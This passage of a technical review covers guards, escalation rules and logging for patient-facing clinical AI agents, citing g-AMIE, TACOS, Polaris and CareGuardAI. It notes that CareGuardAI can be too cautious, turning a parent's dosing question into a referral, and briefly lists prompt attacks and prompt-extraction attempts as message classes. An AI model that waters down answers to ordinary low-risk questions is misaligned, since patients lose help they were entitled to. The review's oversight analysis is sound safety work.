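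The model is instructed not to give advice, but the developers consider this insufficient because worried patients press for answers and a helpful model may provide them. A guard therefore screens every reply before the patient sees it. If the guard finds advice, it revises the reply, up to three times per turn. On a phone call, each revision would lengthen the silence before the patient hears a reply.

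To test the guard, three medical students rated 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations on a five-point scale, from "definitely not advice" to "definitely advice". Agreement among the three was 80%. The developers used the average rating of the two students who agreed most as the correct answer, and the guard was 95.96% accurate against it.

That figure probably overstates the guard's reliability. The developers had tuned its prompt on the same conversations, and leaving out the third student made the labels look less ambiguous than they were. High accuracy would also be easy to reach if few of the turns contained advice.

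The main study compared g-AMIE with a group of 20 early-career physicians and a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. All worked by text and had instructions not to give individual advice. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with g-AMIE and both groups. The actors were told to ask about diagnoses, among other things. Independent physicians then rated the transcripts.

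g-AMIE avoided individual advice in 90.0% of the scenarios (54 of 60), the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 91.7% (55) and the physicians in 71.7% (43). The raters found no definite advice from g-AMIE, compared with 5% of scenarios for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% for the physicians. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and explained that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. One of its doubtful remarks was that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. A physician, by contrast, told a patient that he or she would order blood work.

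Even with the restriction, g-AMIE's interviews were no worse than the clinicians'. The system covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the comparison may underestimate the clinicians, who had no training in this unusual way of working.

These results show that a guarded model can mostly stay within its role in simulated text chats. They don't show how much the guard contributed, because the comparison was with clinicians, not with the same model without its guard. A single rater judged whether each conversation contained advice, although the students had often disagreed about this. With 6 possible violations in 60 scenarios, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 5% to 20%.

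A strict ban on advice could also be dangerous, because it would cover "Call an ambulance," which is a recommendation tailored to the patient. A role guard therefore needs an exception for emergencies. Some of the physicians who reviewed the g-AMIE notes wanted more options than approving a message or requesting a follow-up, including a way to call an ambulance.

How strict the limit on the agent's role should be depends partly on who is supervising. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a version of AMIE presented possible diagnoses to 100 real patients before urgent care appointments. The patients typed, and a physician watched each chat live, ready to stop it if there was a risk of harm, though none had to. After each chat, the supervisor corrected any errors with the patient. The study excluded mental health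 complaints and patients who needed emergency care. Given these exclusions and the live supervision, it is poor evidence for letting an unsupervised agent discuss diagnoses on a routine call.

### One classification for safety and tools

Guards can also check a patient's request against the agent's role limits before the model writes an answer. CareConnect's rule filter does this with a few patterns. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a finer system called TACOS, which sorts each message into one of 21 classes. The class determines whether the message is safe to answer and which external information the answer needs.

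| Group | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, not clinical | Attacks on the system's instructions; attempts to extract its prompt; requests for private information; crime or toxic content; intellectual property | "Show me the address of Kylie Jenner" |
| Unsafe, clinical | Private information supplied by the user; high medical risk; medical crime; self-harm | "Is there a painless way to die?" |
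| Safe, not clinical | Gibberish; irrelevant requests | "How can I make apple pie?" |
| Safe, clinical, no information sought | Symptoms or openings for further questions; distress that calls for empathy | "I have hives appearing on my arms and legs" |
| Safe, clinical, information sought | Eight classes, depending on the sources needed | "Can I take inflammatory painkiller?" |

The last group has eight classes because a question may need any combination of three sources (the patient's record, medical references and information about the app), which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities. "What is metformin?" needs only a drug reference, whereas "Can I take metformin during pregnancy?" also needs the patient's record. A system that used only the drug reference might give an answer that is correct in general but wrong for this patient.

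Seo and colleagues built a Korean dataset of messages, mostly from public sources. A language model labelled the messages and wrote extra ones for rare classes, and five people reviewed the results. The researchers then trained five versions of BERT, a small language model often used as a classifier, and compared them with three larger models that received only instructions and examples.

On the eight information-seeking classes, the BERT models were 71% to 79% accurate. The larger models, all now outdated, reached at most 70% for GPT-4o, 76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 63% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. BERT's clearest advantage was speed. It took about 0.002 seconds per message, compared with about a second for GPT-4o and 2 to 13 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a BERT guard could run before every reply without a noticeable delay.

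Accuracy on all 21 classes was 70% to 76% with 4,200 training examples and 57% to 71% with about 1,600. The best of these smaller models scored less than a percentage point above Claude 3.5 Haiku's best result, and the larger models had only eight classes to choose from. These figures don't support Seo and colleagues' claim that the smaller models still substantially outperform the larger ones.

These accuracy figures also weight all errors equally. Classing a suicidal remark as a plea for empathy is more dangerous than confusing a general medical question with one that needs a reference, which is usually harmless. Another of the paper's experiments shows how overall accuracy can hide serious errors. When the researchers merged nine kinds of toxic message into one class, one BERT model's overall accuracy rose from 83.8% to 88.5%, but its accuracy on toxic messages fell from 97.8% to 93.4%.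 The other four models showed the same pattern, so a developer who chose the version with the higher overall accuracy would get a guard that missed more toxic messages.

TACOS would need changes for phone calls. It classes a message containing a medical record identifier as unsafe, yet the agent asks the patient for one at the identity gate. The guard would have to account for the stage of the call. The taxonomy also fits questions better than passing remarks. A patient who says "I sometimes take a second tablet, to be safe" isn't requesting anything, so the guard might treat the remark as an ordinary description of symptoms. Seo and colleagues haven't yet tested TACOS in a clinical workflow, and they haven't released the data because it contains private information.

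### Laws that require a suicide protocol

New York and California require operators of companion AI systems to have a protocol for suicidal users, but neither law was written for hospital calls. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers AI companions that simulate a sustained human relationship. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a similar protocol.

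Both laws exempt systems used only for customer service, and an agent that makes one call after discharge probably isn't a companion. An agent that phones every week, remembers the patient's garden and asks how she is feeling is closer to the definition. Developers encourage this kind of rapport. In the 2024 Polaris evaluation, nurses playing patients felt the AI had got to know them as a person in 78% of ratings, compared with 58% for human nurses.

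A hospital may want to follow these protocols even where the law doesn't require it. Code can easily check that the agent gave a crisis line number after the suicide guard raised an alert, but it can't check whether the guard missed a call that needed one.

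## How does the system decide whether and how to intervene?

When a guard flags a remark, the system has to choose a response while the patient waits, even though the flag may be wrong. The options range from sending the conversational model a hint to calling an ambulance.

### From a hidden instruction to an ambulance

The table lists the main interventions, roughly from weakest to strongest, with examples from the invented call.

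| Intervention | Example | Cost if the flag was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | The conversational model receives a task to explain the right digoxin dose | A slightly odd reply |
| Clarifying question | "What did you mean by 'not much point going on'?" | A few seconds |
| Fixed script | The system plays approved wording with a crisis line number | The patient feels misunderstood |
| Blocked reply or action | The system holds back the digoxin refill | A late medicine |
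| Review within a day | A nurse reads the transcript and phones the patient | Some of the nurse's time |
| Immediate transfer | A nurse takes over the call | An interrupted call and a nurse pulled from other work |
| Emergency services | An ambulance goes to the patient's home | Fright, expense and lost trust |

The order isn't strict, since holding back a heart medicine could do more harm than a needless call from a nurse. A system can also combine interventions, for example by playing a fixed script while it looks for a nurse.

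Only some of these count as escalation, and definitions differ. In their 2026 paper on Polaris, Mukherjee and colleagues count a call as escalated if it needs an immediate transfer or a review within 24 hours. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, includes a customer-service check that accepts a live transfer or a support ticket for a human specialist, but not a phone number for the customer to ring. By that rule, an agent that reads out a crisis line number to a patient hasn't escalated.

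### How Polaris decides to call a nurse

The 2024 version of Polaris gives this decision to a "human intervention specialist" made up of three language models. Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing a patient who says a problem at work is "a pain in the neck" with one who is at work and says their neck really hurts, since only the second may need a nurse.

The specialist works in three stages:

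1. A symptom detector reads every turn in parallel with the conversational model. If it finds a symptom that might need a human, the system starts a protocol, which is a set of follow-up questions written in advance.
2. The system adds these questions to the conversational model's prompt, and the model asks them. On each turn, a state model checks whether the patient has given all the necessary information.
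3. Once the information is complete, an evaluator decides whether to transfer the call. If it decides against a transfer, the conversational model returns to its script.

To create training data, nurses played patients who mentioned a particular symptom in various ways. They labelled the turn where the symptom came up, the turn where the information was complete, and whether the call needed a human. The developers trained the models on these labels, collected more conversations with the improved models and repeated the process.

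This sequence works for a symptom such as mild new breathlessness, where a triage nurse would also ask a few questions first. It is too slow for crushing chest pain, because the evaluator waits until the protocol is complete. A system built this way needs a way to skip the protocol when a remark is alarming on its own, and a time limit in case the patient changes the subject and never finishes the questions.

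A chain of models can miss cases at each stage. If the detector and the evaluator each recognise 95% of dangerous cases, and their errors are independent, the chain catches about 90%. This specialist makes some of the most serious decisions in the system, but the paper's component tests don't cover it. They cover medicines, lab values, diet, identity checks and hospital policies.

### How likely does danger have to be?

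The right moment to intervene depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the patient is in danger, C_miss the cost of doing nothing when she is, and C_FA the cost of intervening when she isn't (a false alarm). The expected cost of intervening is (1 − p) × C_FA, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Intervening is better when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA,

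which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for intervening is a probability of 1/201, or about 0.5%. The factor of 200 and the rates in the examples below are illustrative. Nobody can measure how many needless transfers are as bad as one missed suicide, but any system that acts above a fixed score has such a ratio built in, even if its developers didn't choose it deliberately.

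*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system for managing blood glucose. Its safety checker escalates any recommendation with a confidence score below 0.7. If the score were the true probability that a recommendation is right, the system would accept up to a 30% chance of error. That threshold makes sense only if letting a wrong recommendation through is about 2.3 times as bad as escalating a correct one.

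A common difficulty with the formula is that the guard's score may not be a true probability. A guard's scores are calibrated if about one in 200 of the turns it scores at 0.5% is dangerous. Checking this takes thousands of labelled turns near the threshold. Coarser scales, such as Amigo's levels from 0 to 3, avoid false precision but leave the developer to guess which level corresponds to 0.5%.

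The formula also assumes that intervening prevents all the harm. If a transfer prevents only half of it, the threshold roughly doubles, to 1%. Each intervention has its own threshold. A needless question is far less of a burden than a needless transfer, so the system can ask a question at a much lower probability than it needs for a transfer.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a hospital's agent makes 100,000 calls and 100 of the patients are at acute risk of suicide. A guard with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 95 of them and raises 999 false alarms among the other 99,900. Its positive predictive value is 95 out of 1,094, or about 9%.

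Ten out of eleven of these transfers are unnecessary. With this weighting of misses against false alarms, the system should still make every one of them, because a 9% chance of acute risk is about 17 times the 0.5% threshold. Among the calls that the guard leaves alone, only 5 in 98,906 are dangerous, far below the threshold. A low positive predictive value is a poor reason to reject a guard when a miss is so much worse than a false alarm.

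Staffing is a better reason to worry. At ten minutes each, 1,094 transfers take 182 hours of nurses' time. If every nurse is busy with a false alarm when a real one arrives, the false alarms have done more harm than taking up ten minutes each, and C_FA was set too low.

The 99% specificity in this example applies to whole calls, but most guards judge each turn. If a guard wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%, of harmless 30-turn calls, which would raise the number of false alarms from 999 to about 2,950. To keep false alarms to 1% of harmless calls, the guard could wrongly flag only one harmless turn in 3,000. MindGuard flagged about 3% of safe turns at its default setting, but it was tested on therapy conversations, where harmless remarks more often resemble dangerous ones.

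### Asking before transferring

A follow-up question works as a second test. In the same example, the agent might ask all 1,094 flagged patients whether they have thoughts of ending their life. Suppose 90% of those at risk say yes, and 5% of the others give an answer that still sounds worrying. The system would then transfer about 135 calls, and 63% of them would involve a patient at risk.

Of the 959 flagged patients who gave reassuring answers, nine or ten (about 1%) are at risk but have denied it, which is twice the threshold. Dropping those flags would avoid 949 needless transfers but add 9.5 misses. If one miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, those misses are as bad as 1,900 false alarms. The system would do better to use the patient's answer to choose between an immediate transfer and a review within a day.

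In the 2026 version of Polaris, specialist models ask targeted follow-up questions, and Mukherjee and colleagues report that this reduced unnecessary escalation while preserving safety. The share of calls escalated fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. But the company's error rate for escalation doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so we can't tell from it how many patients the system wrongly cleared after asking these questions.

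A "no" can also be hard to interpret from a transcript. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) examined how well language models detect frustration in real follow-up calls by a voice agent for eye patients. Most of the researchers work for Ufonia, the company behind the agent. About 59% of the patients' turns were only one or two words long. In 30 calls, human listeners marked 39 one-word turns as frustrated, but each of five models caught only three or four of these from the transcript.

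Sound helped only in some cases. When told to listen to how the patient spoke, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns, but it also flagged 77 of the 278 that weren't frustrated. A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught four of the 39. The test measured frustration rather than suicide risk, and one person labelled most of the calls. Still, a firm "no" and a barely audible one produce the same transcript, so a guard that reads text has little to judge after a yes-or-no question. An open question, such as what the patient meant by "not much point", should give it more words to judge.

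### Adding up weak signals

Amigo's triage guard adds up mild remarks across a call. Under Bayes' rule, each remark should multiply the odds of danger, p / (1 − p), by how much more common it is in dangerous calls than in harmless ones. If the starting probability is 0.1% and a remark is four times as common in dangerous calls, the probability rises to 0.4%, just below the threshold. A second such remark raises it to 1.6%, well above the threshold.

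Multiplying in this way assumes that the remarks are independent evidence, which they often aren't. A woman with heart failure may say she is exhausted and hardly sleeps. Both can be signs of depression, but breathlessness at night would also explain both. A guard that counts them separately will overestimate the danger.

Simple counting rules do not require probabilities. *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a paper on monitoring patients at home, uses fixed blood pressure rules as a baseline. One rule fires on a single extreme reading, such as a systolic pressure above 180. Another fires when at least three of the last ten readings are moderately high, above 140 systolic or 90 diastolic. A call guard could similarly use one rule for an explicit plan and another for repeated hints.

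Limiting the count to the ten most recent readings reduces false alarms on long calls. If 5% of harmless turns contain something that resembles a weak signal, about 19% of harmless 30-turn calls will contain at least three, so a count that never expires will flag many patients merely for talking longer. But the limit can miss two dark remarks at opposite ends of a long call.

More context doesn't necessarily help much, either. When Michael and colleagues gave the models up to six of the patient's earlier turns, accuracy from the transcript improved by only about two percentage points.

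An acute alarm, by contrast, should stay active until a person clears it. Otherwise the system might carry on as normal once the patient returns to her blood pressure readings, a mistake most of Heston's early chatbots made.

### When guards disagree

Two guards may issue tasks on the same turn. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example in which a patient reports a blood pressure of 140 over 90 and blames a bowl of miso soup. The lab specialist supplies the normal range and notes that both numbers are high. The human intervention specialist instructs the conversational model to tell the patient that it will inform the care team. The model prioritizes the human intervention specialist's task. It agrees that salty food can temporarily raise blood pressure and says it will pass the reading on.

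In this design, the conversational model resolves the conflict based on what it learned from examples labelled by physicians and nurses. This produces a smooth reply, but the prioritization is only as reliable as the model's training. Ordinary code could enforce the most important priorities, for instance by withholding every other task until the agent has asked about suicide.

Priority should decide which task comes first, without deleting the others. In the invented call, the suicide guard flags "not much point going on" and the medication guard flags the extra digoxin. Together, the flags raise the possibility that the woman is taking extra tablets to harm herself, which neither guard was checking for. If the suicide guard's task replaces the medication guard's, the nurse may never hear about the tablets.

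Guards can also disagree about the same danger. The system could intervene if any guard raises an alarm, which catches more cases but produces more false alarms. It could instead take a vote, but that can overrule the only guard that detected a problem. In the study of frustration, a simple vote across three models, using both sound and text, was right 66.0% of the time on a balanced set of 150 turns. Two of the models did better using sound alone, at 71.3% and 67.3%. Michael and colleagues calculated that choosing the better input for each turn would have reached 78.0%, but they needed the correct answers to make that choice.

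### Scoring a reply before release

A system also needs a rule for blocking replies, and *CareGuardAI* describes one for written questions. After GPT-4o-mini drafts an answer, two copies of a smaller language model score it from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical). One score measures clinical danger, on a scale adapted from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The other measures the risk of hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported claims. This second score is the higher of two ratings, one for factual errors and one for faulty reasoning.

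The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it sends the evaluators' criticisms back to GPT-4o-mini for another draft. After three failed revisions it blocks the answer and advises the patient to consult a professional. The table shows the share of answers that met both limits.

| Test set | Questions | GPT-4o-mini alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench | 466 | 84.5% | 98.7% |
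| MedSafetyBench | 450 | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| MedHallu | 200 | 60% | 99.5% |

These rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same evaluators that decide whether to release an answer also grade it, and no clinician checked the grades. When the researchers tested the hallucination evaluator on answers already known to be true or false, its AUROC was 0.77, which means it would rank a random true answer as riskier than a random false one about 23% of the time.

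The clinical scores are also suspiciously uniform. In the results table, one MedHallu answer failed and the average score was 2.02, which is possible only if the other 199 answers all scored exactly 2, the highest passing score. An evaluator that scores this way isn't distinguishing between answers. The paper's text gives a different average, 1.8.

About 1% of answers or fewer needed the revision loop. Most of the benefit seems to come from the controller, which classifies the question and gives GPT-4o-mini safety instructions before it writes an answer. Without the controller, the pass rate on MedHallu fell to 39.0%. But that version blocked the other 61.0% of answers without revising any, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have passed after revision.

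The researchers demonstrated revision on deliberately unsafe answers. One gave doses of two fever medicines for a child. The system revised it to say that over-the-counter medicines may help, that the right use depends on age and weight, and that it is best to consult a professional. The revised answer is safer but doesn't answer the parent's question, and the researchers acknowledge that the system can be too cautious with low-risk questions. The system also takes an average of 13.8 seconds per question, which is far too slow for a phone call.

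### Handing the call to a person

In the doxylamine example from the 2024 Polaris paper, the agent tells the patient that the dose is higher than recommended, offers to connect them with a nurse and asks them to stay on the line. It makes sense to give the reason, because a patient who hears only about the transfer may assume something has gone wrong and hang up.

The nurse needs to know why the call was escalated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a handover package that includes the original task, the condition that triggered the escalation with its supporting evidence, and possible next steps labelled as suggestions. For the invented call, the package would contain the woman's exact words about "not much point" and the second tablet, her prescription, and anything the agent has already asked. Her exact words matter because summarising them as "patient expressed low mood"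 would mean making the judgement that the nurse is supposed to make.

*Why AI Must Contextualize, Not Automate, Crisis Hotlines* (Kreyling, 2026) lists what a responder would want from the patient's records, including any history of mental illness, a recent trauma or change of medication, and the date of the last treatment. It also cites a study of 3.7 million patients in which models based on health records identified 38% of those who went on to attempt suicide, at 90% specificity. Kreyling points out that such data can't show the responder what is happening at that moment.

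The person who receives a handover may not absorb it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looks at the handover tools of Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce, which pass on the conversation history or a summary. It finds no description of a test that checks whether the recipient understood the handover. A nurse who has five seconds before the patient speaks will probably read one line, so that line should give the reason for the transfer.

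Someone also has to answer the transferred call. If one transfer in ten goes unanswered, nine or ten of the 95 correctly flagged patients in the earlier example never reach a nurse, about twice as many as the guard missed. The description of Polaris's human intervention specialist doesn't cover unanswered transfers. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a general design for people and AI agents working together, has two relevant rules. A handover between people takes effect only when the recipient accepts it, and a question to a human has a time limit and a default action if nobody replies.

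Under the first rule, the agent would stay on the line until the nurse speaks. By default, the system could try a second nurse, then a crisis line, and create an urgent callback task in case the patient hangs up.

The patient may also refuse a transfer. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents outside medicine, instructs some of its simulated callers to politely decline any transfer and ask the agent to handle the matter itself. The agent can then try another way. Testing refusals is useful, but when a simulated caller accepts, the call ends as soon as the agent announces the transfer, so the test can't detect a transfer that nobody answers.

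The danger determines how far the system should respect a refusal. A patient who doesn't want to discuss her tablets with a nurse can be called back tomorrow. If a patient has described a plan to kill herself and has the means beside her, a human should decide whether to send emergency services without her agreement. The dispatcher will need her current location, which may differ from the address in her record.

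### Should the agent keep talking to a caller in crisis?

Kreyling, an executive at the health technology company NeuroFlow, argues that contact with a person in crisis should never be automated and that voice AI should not be used on crisis lines. In his view, a voice agent can't establish trust, interpret the nuances of such a conversation or reliably make the necessary judgements.

The evidence gives him some support on judgement, since a chatbot carried on as normal after 7.6% of simulated disclosures even with MindGuard's warnings. The evidence on trust is less clear. In the 2024 evaluation of Polaris, nurses playing patients felt comfortable confiding in the AI in 88.9% of ratings and in human nurses in 88.8%. But Mukherjee and colleagues were testing their own company's product, and the nurses were acting out routine calls.

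The case for having the agent continue the call is that it is already on the line. Someone who calls a crisis line expects a person, and a hospital can staff that line with people. By contrast, a patient on a call about her heart medicines has told the agent something, perhaps because it was easier than telling a nurse. If the agent goes silent or plays hold music, she may conclude that she shouldn't have spoken.

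These positions conflict mainly over the minutes before a human answers. A narrow role for the agent seems defensible during that wait. It can tell the patient that it is getting a nurse, ask whether she is safe right now, and stay on the line, while leaving the assessment and any counselling to the nurse. If no nurse is available, the wait could last an hour. Hospitals choose when their agents call patients, so they can at least avoid times when nobody is on duty to take a transfer.

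## What is logged, and who reviews it?

During a call, the system has to save the scores, hidden instructions and discarded drafts behind the agent's words. If the patient later comes to harm, somebody will need these details to work out what each guard did and when. A recording contains none of them, and running the guard again may not recover them. The developer may have changed the model or the threshold since the call, and a language model can give different outputs for the same input.

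### One intervention, field by field

The table shows a possible log entry for the remark about "not much point going on" in the invented call. The values are also invented, and the scores use the guard's own scale.

| Field | Entry | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Audio reference | Call 4471, 11:42 to 11:44 | Hearing her tone and checking the transcript |
| Transcript | Turn 31: "There's not much point going on" | Seeing the words the guard received |
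| Versions | Suicide guard 3.2, escalation rules 7 | Testing the same guard again |
| Input window | Turns 22 to 31 | Seeing how much context the guard had |
| Score and thresholds | 0.62 (0.40 to ask, 0.80 to transfer) | Judging how close the decision was |
| Verdict | Possible passive suicidal thoughts | Comparing with the nurse's judgement |
| Action | Draft about salt discarded; agent asked what she meant | Checking that the action fitted the verdict |
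| Delay | Guard finished 550 ms after she stopped speaking; question began at 1,200 ms | Finding slow guards |
| Linked entry | Turn 33: score 0.86, transfer requested at 12:03 | Following the alarm to its end |
| Human response | Nurse accepted the call at 12:41 | Measuring the wait |
| Outcome | Passive thoughts, no plan; extra digoxin on two days that week; cardiologist told the same day | Labelling the flag as correct |

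She mentioned the second digoxin tablet on turn 14, which was outside the suicide guard's input window. A reviewer who finds that the two dangers were never connected would need to widen that window or pass the medication guard's findings to the suicide guard. Retraining the suicide guard on the same ten turns wouldn't help.

The log needs to record which of the agent's words the system actually played before any interruption, as the false agreements in the freight negotiations showed. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents outside medicine, found other faults when its developers audited the automatic verdicts on 228 calls. Some logs had outdated interruption markers, missing tool results or events in the wrong order. In a clinical log, events in the wrong order could make it look as if a dose check had finished before the agent approved a refill, when it finished afterwards.

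Developers are more likely to leave out what the human did than what the system did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs concentrate on system events such as inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation, oversight and repair. To capture these breakdowns on a phone call, the log would need to record whether the nurse accepted the transfer, what she already knew when she began to speak, and whether she disagreed with the guard.

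### Guards that didn't intervene

A log that contains only interventions can't show what the guards missed. Suppose 100 calls in a year contain a real sign of suicide risk. On 80, the suicide guard flags the danger and the system acts. On 12, the guard's score stays below the threshold; on 5, the guard times out; and on 3, it raises a flag but another guard's task takes priority. A log of interventions would include the 80 successes but none of the 20 failures.

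When the log includes the other 20 calls, a developer can separate the guard's performance from the system's. The guard flagged 83 of the 95 calls on which it gave an answer (87%), but the system acted on only 80 of 100. A lower threshold or better training might catch some of the 12 calls the guard didn't flag, and a faster guard would help with the 5 on which it gave no answer. The 3 calls that the guard flagged but the system didn't act on need a change to the priority rules.

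A timeout needs its own status in the log so nobody mistakes it for a harmless turn. For laboratory software, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* proposes an explicit failed status that sends the case to a human whenever the system can't automatically repair a missing, contradictory or stale result.

Polaris's follow-up calls after discharge often exceed 60 turns, according to Mukherjee and colleagues. Thirty guards running on every turn of such a call would produce more than 1,800 verdicts, but the score, version and time logged for each take up very little space compared with the audio.

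### Two passes over the same call

Polaris also fills in forms from its conversations, such as health questionnaires and contact details, and it does this twice. Mukherjee and colleagues write the call as a sequence of utterances D = (u₁, …, u_T) and the form as a list of values y = (y₁, …, y_K), one per question. Each yₖ is either a value of the right type, such as a date, or ⊥ if the field is empty.

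The first pass runs during the call. One component detects which question the agent and patient are discussing, and another extracts an answer from the nearby turns. The developers limited the second component to nearby turns because a model that looks too far back may attach an answer to the wrong question. For fields such as medicine names, phone numbers and dates, the agent reads the value back, and the system saves it only if the patient confirms it.

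The second pass runs after the call and reads the whole transcript. It collects candidate answers and their supporting evidence for every field, without relying on how the first pass matched answers to questions. An arbitration step then compares the two passes' answers and chooses a final value or marks the field unresolved.

Suppose the agent asks the woman with heart failure about swelling, and she replies that her ankles are fine but she's up four pounds since Sunday. When the agent later asks about her weight, she says "like I told you". The live pass may leave the weight field blank. The second pass can recover the answer in time for the form, but too late for the agent to ask about breathlessness on the same call.

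The log should keep the live form as well as the final one. If the first pass recorded one digoxin tablet and the second corrected this to "sometimes two", the medication guard may have used the first value. A reviewer who had only the corrected form would blame the guard for an extraction error.

To measure accuracy, the company had people check every form field in a random 2.5% of its production calls during two periods in late 2025.

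| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that needed correction | 0.117% | 0.17% |
| Calls with at least one corrected field | 0.58% | 0.44% |

The call-level rate is more useful for a hospital. At about 0.5%, 100,000 such calls would produce errors in about 500 patients' forms. The two rates moved in opposite directions between the two periods. If the forms were of similar length in both, affected calls in the second period averaged nearly twice as many wrong fields, which suggests that a few calls went badly wrong.

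Of the calls with an error, 60% involved a problem outside the form-filling model, in speech recognition or the surrounding software, including cases where nobody had configured form filling. The other 40% came from the model's detection or extraction. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report how many calls they audited. They chose the sample to cover varied uses and call lengths, so if some kinds of call were overrepresented, the raw percentages would need reweighting.

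All these figures describe the form after arbitration, so they don't show how many errors the second pass removed. The company's comparison table gives a form-filling error rate of 15.0% for the conversational model alone and 0.5% for the full system, but the second pass is not the only difference between the two. *Auto Review* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many errors a first pass leaves. On another developer's calls to verify insurance benefits, reviewers had to correct 10% to 13% of the values in the three most frequently corrected fields, which included names and reference numbers. The average field probably needed fewer corrections.

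### Review after the call

Polaris's developer scores every call with automated raters, language models trained on clinicians' labels. Most of the scoring criteria concern manner, such as tone, empathy, coherence and depth of clarification, though the raters also score adherence to policy. Such a rater could give full marks to a warm, coherent call in which the agent never returned to the digoxin.

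An automated rater can look for hazards instead. *MATRIX* (2025) built one with Gemini 2.5 Pro and reports a sensitivity of 0.999 and an F1 of 0.96 for detecting hazards. It also reports that the rater did better than clinicians in a blinded assessment of 240 dialogues. The sensitivity and F1 imply a precision of about 92%, which would be lower on routine calls because hazards are much rarer there than in these simulated dialogues.

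Clinicians review fewer calls in more depth. Mukherjee and colleagues describe reviews of transcripts, escalation logs and incident reports, which lead to changes in the verifiers and escalation rules. Before launch, the company used three tiers of review. Clinicians playing patients flagged possible errors, trained nurses judged whether each flag was valid and how serious the error was, and physicians decided the complex cases.

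In *Think FAST*, a framework for reviewing patients' written chats with an AI weight-loss coach, trained reviewers rate both single turns and whole dialogues. A guard log needs both kinds of rating, because a reviewer can find a wrong dose in a single turn but must review the whole call to notice a failure to come back to the dose.

Reviewers can then adjust a threshold, if the log includes scores for turns the guard did not act on. Suppose these scores show that a lower threshold would have caught four more dangerous calls and added 300 needless transfers. At the earlier weighting of 200 false alarms to one miss, the four catches justify up to 800 false alarms, so the change is worthwhile. The developer should confirm this on later calls, because a threshold chosen to fit one set of calls will look better on that set than it really is. Replaying an old call is reliable only up to the point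 where the new guard would have interrupted, because the interruption would have changed what the patient said next.

### Reviewing only the flagged calls

Reviewing only flagged calls lets a hospital measure positive predictive value but not sensitivity, which also depends on the dangerous calls that were never flagged. Hospitals will be tempted to review only the flagged calls because most of the danger is there.

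In the earlier example of 100,000 calls, the guard flagged 95 of 100 dangerous ones and raised 999 false alarms. Reviewers who read only the 1,094 flagged calls would find 95 dangerous ones and calculate a sensitivity of 100%. They would get the same result if the guard had caught only 5, because they would never see the calls it missed. The three-tier review before Polaris's launch has a milder form of this problem, because an error that the first clinician didn't notice never reached the nurses. *VAmoS Part Deux* acknowledges the problem in its audit, which mostly targeted suspected errors and so gives a biased estimate of how often the automatic verdicts were wrong.

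The remedy is to add a random sample of the calls that no guard flagged. If reviewers read a share f of those calls and find m dangerous ones, the estimate is

sensitivity ≈ TP / (TP + m/f),

where TP is the number of flagged calls that were truly dangerous. This estimate has no built-in tilt towards 100%, but it's extremely imprecise when danger is rare. A 2.5% sample of the 98,906 unflagged calls contains about 2,473, and there is an 88% chance that it includes none of the five misses. Finding none would still be compatible with up to 0.12% of unflagged calls being dangerous (one-sided 95% bound). That is about 120 calls, which would put the guard's sensitivity at only 44%. If the sample happened to include one miss, it would count as 40, and the estimate would be 70%.

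A 2.5% audit is therefore adequate for form errors, which affect one call in 200, but much too small for missed suicide risk. Reviewers can find more misses by focusing on calls that scored just below the threshold, had a timeout or received a low score from an automated rater. They still need the random sample to estimate how many misses remain in the other calls. Later events, such as an emergency visit for digoxin poisoning, can also reveal misses that nobody would have found by reading transcripts.

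### Who is responsible for supervision

Jayaraman and colleagues, a taskforce of experts from industry, academia and clinical informatics, warn that using patient-facing agents without adequate plans for human supervision raises serious safety, privacy and equity concerns. They sort the risks into four levels in a consensus framework, a preprint submitted in June 2026 and not yet peer-reviewed.

| Level | Examples of what the framework asks for |
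|---|---|
| Agent | Validated transcription, mandatory conversation checklists, escalation triggers that testers have tried to defeat |
| Data | Secure identity checks, high-quality data, governance |
| Patient | Equitable access, suitability of the patient for an AI call, clear routes to a human |
| Clinician | Priorities among alerts, defined liability, authority to overrule the system |

The framework is based on expert judgement and five example uses, so it lists things to plan for but provides no evidence that the measures work. Of the items on the list, the clinician's authority to overrule the system affects the log most directly. If the log doesn't record overrides, nobody can tell whether nurses are correcting a poor guard or dismissing a good one out of fatigue.

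Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, says health systems need governance structures that define who is accountable for an AI tool's risks over its whole life. Clear accountability seems particularly important for voice agents because the vendor typically holds the scores while the hospital learns what happened to the patient, and both are needed to count misses.

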